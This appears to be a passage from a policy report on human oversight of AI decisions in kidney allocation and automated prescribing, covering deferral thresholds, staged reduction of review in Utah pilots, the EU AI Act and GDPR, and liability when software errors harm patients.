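The rules resolved 93.5 percent of the test kidneys and deferred 6.5 percent. The models contradicted each other on only 350 of the deferred kidneys, and neither was confident about the other 1,043. Close calls were most common among medium-quality kidneys. For the lowest-quality kidneys, those with a KDPI above 85 percent, both models supported the same action about 95 percent of the time.

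### How far to trust the 93.5 percent

An accuracy of 0.565 is low for decisions that the system would make without a person. The confidence interval describes the average for a type of kidney, not the outcome for a particular one. If the system is almost certain that centres accept 58 percent of some type early, it should recommend leaving the sequence, but that choice will look wrong for 58 percent of those kidneys. Some of the low accuracy therefore comes from the chosen *β*. But the decision tree also did badly on the study's own measure of cost, averaging 0.287 per kidney compared with 0.224 for the complex model.

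The kidneys that only one model was confident about were harder to predict than those the system deferred. Pollack and colleagues tested a stricter version that defers these kidneys too. It had a lower average cost, but it deferred 20.6 percent of kidneys, more than three times as many as the original version.

The complex model stood in for a human reviewer on all the deferred kidneys, so its 0.704 accuracy doesn't measure how well staff would do. Staff might do better because they know a particular surgeon is looking for this kind of kidney, or worse because they follow a habit that wastes good ones.

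Like the models that predict offer acceptance, these rules were derived from centres' past decisions, which were not necessarily right. Early acceptance also fell from 71.8 percent of kidneys in the first four years to 57.8 percent from 2023. The researchers assigned donors to the test data at random, so the test kidneys came from the same years as the training data, and the results don't show how the rules would perform in later years if acceptance kept changing. For almost a quarter of donors, the researchers also had to infer which kidney a centre had accepted early, because the records did not distinguish left from right.

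The benefit is similarly uncertain. The system would have flagged 1,920 of 2,738 discarded test kidneys with a KDPI below 85 percent, and the researchers project that about 3,700 of the kidneys unused in 2023 could have been candidates for faster placement. But a flagged kidney still needs a recipient, and the system doesn't recommend where to send it. Its error rates also imply that it would have taken out of sequence about 2,400 test kidneys that centres would have accepted early anyway.

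### Who should choose *β*?

At *β* = 0.5, skipping patients unnecessarily is treated as half as bad as leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order. If skipping them were treated as twice as bad, the threshold would fall to 1/3, and a kidney with an even chance of early acceptance would stay in the normal order instead of leaving it. Choosing *β* is a value judgment, like choosing the weights in a ranking formula.

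The chosen threshold also favours skipping more than it appears to. At that value, two of every three kidneys would have found an early taker, so staff would depart from the order unnecessarily twice for each hard-to-place kidney. Only about 58 percent of the hard-to-place kidneys would otherwise go to waste. Even if the faster route saved all of those, staff would make about 3.4 unnecessary departures for each kidney saved. If it saved half, they would make almost seven.

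The system would have sent roughly 37 percent of the test kidneys out of sequence, compared with 22.6 percent of actual transplants in 2024. The comparison is rough because the two groups of kidneys differ, but a committee that wanted fewer kidneys sent out of sequence would be unlikely to choose this *β*. Patients and clinicians should see the consequences of several values of *β* before the OPTN or anyone else picks one.

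Staff could review every recommendation to skip patients, so capacity is not a strong reason to automate this decision either. The study's data include 25,684 kidneys from 2024, a little over one a day for each procurement organisation, and staff already handle every one. Keeping a kidney in sequence follows existing policy and needs no special approval. The software could still warn staff early, while a person remains responsible for any departure from the order.

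### Auditing the rules instead of the kidneys

The complete set of rules that could trigger an action is short enough for people to read. Pollack and colleagues had 113 rules after merging some branches of the decision tree. A doctor who spent half an hour on each rule would need about 57 hours to audit them all, while spending three minutes on each of the 21,574 kidneys would take almost 1,080 hours.

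The researchers had an AI agent based on GPT-6 do a trial audit. It chose 18 research papers and two official documents, compared the rules with them, and proposed one of three outcomes for each rule:

- *Keep the action*: 62 rules.
- *Refer to a doctor*: 43 rules, because the evidence was mixed or the rule was too general.
- *Consider the opposite action*: eight rules, all of which had recommended leaving the sequence.

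Six of the eight reversals concerned high creatinine, including the rule based on 86 kidneys. A recent kidney injury can raise a donor's creatinine, and the agent cited studies in which kidneys with such injuries did not fail sooner after transplant. Surgeons may therefore have been refusing some of these kidneys needlessly.

But that doesn't show that these kidneys should stay in the normal order. The rule predicts whether centres will accept a kidney quickly, while the studies measured how long it lasts after transplant. If surgeons keep refusing a good kidney, it deteriorates while it is offered in sequence, so its quality is a reason to find a willing centre faster. Pollack and colleagues acknowledge that for one such rule, the reversal depends on surgeons changing what they accept. It might be better to show surgeons the evidence.

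The audit had other weaknesses. The agent chose the literature and devised the criteria itself, and its instructions encouraged it to be permissive about keeping or reversing rules. It wrote individual reasons for the eight reversals and some of the referrals, but sorted most rules by group. No clinician has yet validated its judgements. If people accepted them, 81 percent of the test kidneys would remain eligible for automation, and the other 19 percent would go to a person.

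Reading the rules is still useful, because some contain conditions that no doctor would choose. One rule applies only if the record does not list California as the donor's state. That might reflect how hospitals there work, but it isn't a medical reason to skip patients, and a doctor could quickly remove that condition. Auditors should also check which kidneys no rule covers, since reading the existing rules won't show this.

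### Loosening review in stages

A new system has no record to show which cases it handles well, so an organisation can start by reviewing every case, then review fewer as evidence accumulates. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes such a plan for Nolla Health's software, which prescribes acne treatment to patients who fill in a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the plan's stages.

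| Patients | Minimum duration | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Four weeks | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| Up to 500 | Eight weeks | A doctor reviews every case after the software has issued the prescription, at least weekly |
| Later patients | – | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation to a person |

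The pilot starts with a human in the loop and ends with software that acts by itself. Before moving to each new stage, the company must show 95 percent agreement between the software and doctors, have no serious adverse events and get the state's written approval.

These are sensible requirements, but 100 patients can't provide much evidence. If doctors agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate could be from about 89 to 98 percent. If none of the 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent. Serious harm from acne treatment is probably much rarer than that, so the pilot would probably pass even if the software doubled the risk. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients with no serious reactions.

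The agreement rate also depends on how the company counts agreement. Utah started an earlier pilot in which software from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases in the first five months. The first doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved in 97 percent. A second opinion sought only after a disagreement can raise the rate but not lower it. Here, the software would meet a 95 percent target only if the second doctor's approvals counted.

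The second doctor usually disagreed with the first doctor's request, which suggests that doctors also disagree with each other. A fair test would compare how often the software agrees with a doctor to how often two doctors agree. The acne pilot's first stage could measure both, because two doctors review each case independently.

The renewal pilot also shows how much work deferral can leave for doctors. The software did not recommend renewal in 28 percent of cases, and doctors considered 31 percent of its clinical escalations too cautious. At 10,000 requests a day, sending 28 percent to a doctor for three minutes each would take 140 hours of doctors' time daily. The company says it can adjust the software to approve more requests, which would reduce the workload. But each adjustment could also let through renewals that a doctor should have stopped, so the state should require testing for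 each one.

### What evidence should permit each step?

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the renewal pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, because a patient may have developed side effects or need a different dose. The state refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), pointing out that a doctor still approved every renewal. That is a good defence of the first phase, but it doesn't answer the objection to later phases, when no doctor would see most renewals beforehand. The American College of Physicians (ACP) similarly wrote to the board that agreement rates alone do not establish that the software is safe to use independently.

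Before doctors stop approving prescriptions in advance, the company should show that doctors can find and undo a mistake before it does serious harm. A doctor who learns after a week that an acne cream is unsuitable can tell the patient to stop using it, but the same delay could be dangerous with a blood-pressure drug. Automation bias could also make doctors agree with the software often, so they should record their own decision on some cases before seeing the software's, and the company should plant some errors to test whether doctors catch them.

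Disagreements need to be weighed by severity as well as counted, because one dangerous prescription matters more than ten debatable ones. Utah does some of this in its renewal pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports that the company rated its disagreements with doctors from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Nobody had reported a serious incident, but outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately. The state did not yet have strong evidence of benefits.

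The move from reviewing every case to reviewing samples should depend on what happened to patients, including those the software turned away. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires separate monthly agreement rates for approvals and refusals, so a good record on one cannot hide a poor record on the other. Because the acne software works partly from photographs, its results should also be acceptable for each range of skin colour, with enough patients in each range to judge this.

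The sample size should then depend on the fault reviewers need to detect. Suppose the acne software issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes the same mistake in ten of them. A 10 percent sample has about a 35 percent chance of missing all ten in the first month. With 200 prescriptions and two mistakes, the chance of missing both is about 81 percent. A small service may therefore need to review every case for longer than a large one, even if its software is equally good.

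A procurement organisation could test the kidney system before it affected any patient. The software would record a recommendation for each kidney, and staff would decide as usual without seeing it. After several months, the organisation could check how often the software would have skipped patients for a kidney that a centre accepted early, and whether staff did better on the cases the software deferred. The organisation could then show staff the recommendations, while still requiring their approval for any departure from the sequence.

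Permission to reduce review should also be easy to withdraw. The affected cases should return to full review when the model is updated, a drug is added to its list or errors suddenly rise, and stay there until the evidence is good enough again. The organisation needs to keep enough reviewers to resume full review, and should not dismiss them because the software is doing well.

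## What do the rules require, and who answers for harm?

Utah's review conditions bind only the companies in its pilots. The best-known general requirement for human oversight is Article 14 of the AI Act, a 2024 European Union law that sets stricter rules for riskier systems. Article 14 covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, and its duties begin in December 2027.

### What Article 14 requires

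The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

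Oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider builds some of them into the software and leaves others to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital would breach this duty if it named a junior doctor as overseer but did not let that doctor disagree with the software.

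Article 14 does not require a person to approve each output, except for some biometric identification, so a human on the loop can be enough. It also sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself, because planted errors misled even the doctors trained in AI in the Pakistani trial.

### When the duties begin

The duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

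| Type of high-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as deciding who receives public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that are regulated products, or safety components of them, under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design, but by 2 August 2030 at the latest if intended for public authorities |

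The standards would give companies detailed instructions for complying. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and the amendments mostly cosmetic, a way for the EU to gain time. Under the exemption for older systems, a private company that launches its software early can avoid the duties until it changes the design, which gives it a reason to put off a redesign that would fix a fault.

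Organisations must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whether they use ordinary software or high-risk systems. Since the 2026 amendments, they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Is ordering stock high-risk?

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system by its intended purpose. A provider cannot avoid the high-risk category just by requiring a person to approve the output. It also cannot split a high-risk task among several AI agents and have each assessed separately if their combined output materially influences the decision.

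The list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary stock ordering. Its entry for critical infrastructure covers digital networks, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity, but not food or medicines, so software that orders insulin has the same status as software that orders ordinary consumer goods.

Tools that manage warehouse workers can be high-risk. One example in the draft is a scheduler that ranks workers by punctuality, ratings and how often they accept shifts, then assigns the most important shifts to the best performers. A system that tracks parcels and alerts only the employee in charge is not high-risk. Software that scores suppliers usually isn't either, because the relevant entries concern people rather than companies.

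### Is organ ranking high-risk?

The answer is less clear for organ ranking, partly because some ranking programs may not legally be AI. The Act defines an AI system as one that can infer how to produce an output, and its introductory text excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A program that adds points for waiting time could fall outside that definition. A survival model fitted to data from past patients is more likely to count as AI, although Commission guidance from 2025 excludes some simple regression methods. The 2026 amendments add to the uncertainty because their list of AI technologies for safety assessors includes "expert and knowledge-based systems", which often use written rules.

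If the program is AI, it could be high-risk in either of two ways. One is under Annex III, which includes systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare. The Commission's draft guidance counts a system that distributes scarce home-care hours among eligible people as high-risk. Allocating scarce organs seems closely comparable, even though patients on a transplant list have already qualified and the software only decides their order. The draft's other examples of prioritisation concern social housing and income support, so applying it to organs is an inference from provisional guidance.

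The second route is medical-device law. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a purpose such as diagnosis, prognosis or treatment. A tool that predicts how long a kidney would last in a named patient plausibly qualifies, but the maker of a ranking program could argue that the program only manages a queue. An AI device is high-risk if it needs approval from an independent assessor, called a notified body, as devices in Class IIa and above generally do, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. Software that informs treatment decisions is normally Class IIa or higher. But a hospital that builds a device for its own use may not need a notified body, and its software could then fall outside this route.

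The Act lets people ask for an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them if the system is high-risk under Annex III, but not if it is high-risk only as a product. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where product law already protects people well enough to limit the Act's own requirements, including human oversight. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would move medical devices to a part of Annex I where Article 14 does not apply directly. The 2026 amendments moved machinery there but left medical devices where they were.

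Even a clear classification would not make a ranking fair. *Allocating organs through algorithms and equitable access to transplantation* finds that European law only partly protects equal access to organs, and that unfairness can come from political choices made before anyone writes the software. The five-year limit in the British liver score was one such choice.

### Does the Act cover drug discovery?

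The Act exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A company's own molecule generator fits this exemption well. The exemption is more doubtful for a general chatbot that chemists use, because its developer did not build it specifically for research. Lawyers can also disagree about a commercial platform that supports both research and other business decisions.

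The dispute matters little for molecule ranking, because proposing a molecule is not a listed high-risk use and a molecule generator is not normally a regulated product. It matters more when the same company uses AI to decide which volunteers can safely join a trial, because that software affects people directly and may be a medical device.

### Decisions by software alone

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions when a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it with safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. If the decision uses health data, the organisation needs explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest.

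In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, there could have been a gap in the woman's legal protection, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA claimed to have made no decision.

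This reasoning could apply to a ranked organ list. Clinicians decide whether to accept the kidney for the first patient. If they do, nobody considers the patient in 30th place, whose result depends entirely on the ranking. The clinicians' approval is human involvement in the first patient's case but not in the 30th patient's.

The comparison with the SCHUFA case is imperfect because that case concerned a contract and a score about one person, whereas a patient's rank also depends on who else is waiting. A low rank for one kidney also matters less than a refused loan if the patient will be near the top of the list for the next. But a patient whom the formula ranks low for every kidney is in a position closer to that of someone refused a loan.

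Even if Article 22 applies, nobody would have to approve every rank by hand. A country could authorise the ranking by law and give patients an explanation, a way to correct their data and a person who will reconsider their case. These safeguards would help the patient in 30th place more than an extra approval of the first patient's offer would.

Britain has since relaxed its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make significant decisions without human involvement in many more cases, provided they inform people and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and a routine click on "approve" does not qualify. The older restrictions largely remain for health data, so the change does little to loosen the rules for organ ranking. The European Commission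 has also proposed amendments to the GDPR, but they were still under negotiation when White & Case published *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

Article 22 has little bearing on supply-chain and drug-discovery decisions, because ordering 400 cartons or discarding a molecule is not a decision about a person.

### What medicines regulators expect

In January 2026 the European Medicines Agency and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) jointly published ten short, non-binding principles for AI in drug development. They include designing AI around human values, matching safeguards to the risk, defining exactly what a model is for, documenting the data and monitoring the model throughout its use. Under one principle, developers should assess the complete system, including how people interact with the AI. A company that relies on a toxicologist to catch a model's mistakes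 should therefore test the toxicologist and the model together.

The FDA had gone into more detail in draft guidance a year earlier. It proposed seven steps for establishing whether a model is credible enough for a particular purpose:

1. Define the question the model will help answer.
2. Define the model's role in answering it.
3. Assess the risk.
4. Plan how to show that the model is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
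6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for that role.

The risk in the third step depends on how much the model influences the decision and how bad a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model's output alone determines which trial participants can go home after a dose and which must stay for 24 hours of monitoring, so both the model's influence and the possible harm are high. In another, a model checks how full vials are on a production line, but its influence is reduced because staff also independently test samples before releasing the batch.

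The FDA's draft guidance excludes drug discovery. It does not cover a model that ranks a million molecules, but it could cover the same model if the company later used its toxicity prediction as evidence that a first human dose was safe. The exclusion makes sense while experiments stand between the prediction and any patient. FDA guidance, draft or final, describes the agency's current thinking and does not bind companies.

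In July 2025, the European Union proposed stricter rules for factories in a draft Annex 22 to its manufacturing standards. For tasks that directly affect patient safety or product quality, the draft would exclude generative AI and allow only models that no longer learn during use and always give the same output for the same input. For less critical work, a company could use a language model if qualified staff checked whether its output was suitable.

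Under the draft Annex 22, a company that tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision must keep records of that person's reviews and may have to check every output. The draft also calls for models to defer by marking a case "undecided" when their confidence is too low.

### A wrong order for a scarce medicine

None of these rules settles who compensates people harmed by a mistake. Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent confuses packs with single vials during a shortage and orders a tenth of the antibiotic the hospital needs. The supplier sells the rest elsewhere, and a patient who needed the drug dies.

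The order would probably bind the hospital. In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a model law on automated contracting, which countries can choose to enact. Under it, a contract remains valid even if no person reviewed the software's actions. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, those actions count as the actions of whoever uses the software. But the supplier could not hold the hospital to an order that the hospital could not reasonably have expected the agent to place, such as one for 100 times the normal amount, if the supplier knew or should have known that the order was unexpected.

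The model law would not compensate the patient's family. They could sue the software's developer under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products put on the market or first used after 9 December 2026. The family would have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the death, but not that the developer was careless. A court could order the developer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity made the defect or its role in the death excessively difficult to prove, the court could presume it once the family had shown that it was likely.

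The claim would still be difficult, because a pharmacist might have found another supplier or a doctor might have chosen a different drug. The family could also argue that the hospital was negligent to let software order a scarce medicine without a check on the quantity. The directive does not cover the hospital's own financial losses, so the hospital would have to rely on its contract with the developer, which may cap the amount it can recover.

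### A declined organ

Suppose a prediction tool reads a donor's creatinine result in the wrong unit and reports that the kidney will probably fail. The surgeon declines the kidney, and the patient dies before another offer arrives.

In an English negligence case, the court would consider whether a responsible body of transplant surgeons would have done the same, and whether their reasons have a logical basis. If the correct result was on the screen beside an implausible score, the surgeon would find it hard to defend relying on the score. If the surgeon could see only the score, the hospital or the developer would bear more of the responsibility. Following the software is therefore not a complete defence, and a surgeon who overrides it is not automatically negligent.

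The family would also have to show that the error probably changed the outcome. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's delay in referring a man with cancer had reduced his chance of surviving for ten years from 42 to 25 percent. He lost the case because his chance had been below half even before the delay. Under this rule, a very ill transplant patient could lose a real chance of survival through a software error and receive no compensation. Some American states do compensate people for a lost chance.

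In the European Union, the family could also sue the tool's developer. Under the new directive, the developer cannot reduce its liability just because someone else's mistake contributed to the harm, so it could not avoid liability by arguing that the surgeon should have noticed the wrong unit. It might recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards.

### A toxic drug candidate

Suppose a model predicts that a new drug will not damage the liver, so the company skips a test on human liver cells. Three volunteers in the first trial suffer liver failure.

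The volunteers would normally turn first to the trial's sponsor, the company responsible for running it. European law requires countries to ensure that sponsors have insurance or a similar arrangement to compensate injured participants. That protection depends on how much money is available to pay claims. TeGenero, the small company that developed TGN1412, had limited insurance and became insolvent within months of the 2006 trial.

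In a negligence claim, the parties would dispute whether a careful sponsor would have trusted the prediction without the cell test. Approval by a regulator and an ethics committee would help the sponsor's defence but not settle the matter, especially if the sponsor had not told them how badly the model performed on similar drugs. In many EU countries, a manufacturer can avoid strict product liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence would be weak if an ordinary cell test would have revealed the danger.

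Blaming the chemist who shortlisted the molecule would make little sense, because the chemist judged whether it was worth making, and other people decided that it was safe to give to a volunteer.

### Does a named reviewer protect the patient or the company?

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who work with an automated system are often blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In her analogy, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its maker.

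Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent a signal to close a valve, but operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. Early accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes more than the misleading panel. The question of who was responsible also arose after one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

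The driver's inattention was a failing, so Elish's argument does not excuse every reviewer. It is strongest when an organisation creates the conditions for failure. If a planner has 20 seconds to check each order and misses an incorrect quantity, the manager who set that pace made the error likely. Blaming the planner also leaves the next planner working at the same pace.

However, removing the named person can leave an injured patient with nobody to turn to. The developer can say the hospital misused the tool, and the hospital can say the tool misled its staff. The woman in the SCHUFA case faced this problem over a loan. A named person can reopen a case, explain what happened and correct a record within days, while a lawsuit against a software company may take years.

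Both arguments can be right, because the person who answers questions need not be the one who pays or is punished. Employers are often liable for their employees' negligence, and the new directive stops developers from using a reviewer's mistake to reduce what they owe. Neither rule fully protects a surgeon from professional discipline or a planner from dismissal. To protect them, investigators need a record of what the reviewer could see, how much time the reviewer had and whether the organisation allowed the reviewer to say no.
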